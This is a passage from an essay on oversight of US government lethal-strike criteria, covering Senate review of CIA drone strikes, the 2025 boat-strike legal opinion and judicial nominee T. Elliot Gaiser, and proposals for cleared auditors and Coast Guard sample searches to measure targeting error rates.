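Legislators have clearance and do not work for the president. Under Obama, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed records of CIA drone strikes every month. In February 2013 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said that the strikes had typically killed fewer than ten civilians a year. Her figures came from the executive branch, which reportedly counted unidentified men of military age as combatants. A committee that accepts the government's definition of a civilian can miss the largest error in the count of civilian deaths, even if it examines every strike.

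Members of Congress and their staff could read the boat-strike opinion from mid-November 2025. One senator said afterwards that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". He could not publish the passages that led him to say so, and the strikes continued. Alaska Native News' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue ‘Murder’ Spree* says that in late 2026 Hegseth narrowly avoided impeachment over the campaign and other alleged war crimes.

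Senators have more leverage when the president wants something from them. In 2014 Obama nominated David Barron, who had written the al-Awlaki opinion, to an appeals court, and the administration let senators see the opinion on the eve of the vote. Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own* suggests that the same could happen with T. Elliot Gaiser, whose office produced the boat-strike opinion and whom Trump has nominated as a judge in Texas. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly* reports that Republican senator John Cornyn blocked a committee vote on Gaiser on 18 November, but because of Gaiser's thin ties to Texas and lack of trial experience.

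None of these reviewers routinely measures how often a criterion picks out the wrong people. Independent auditors with security clearance could do so by running the kind of sample audit that a score threshold needs. They would report the result to the legislature and to the lawyer who cleared the criterion. If they checked a sample of 60 cases and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 5 per cent. A government could publish such figures without revealing the criterion.

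Most of the evidence from past boat strikes has sunk, so auditors could not use those strikes to check the criteria. But the Coast Guard could stop and search a random sample of the boats that meet the criteria. That would show how often those boats carry drugs, without killing anyone, though even a high rate would not make the crews lawful targets. It would also raise the question of why the Coast Guard could not stop the other boats too.
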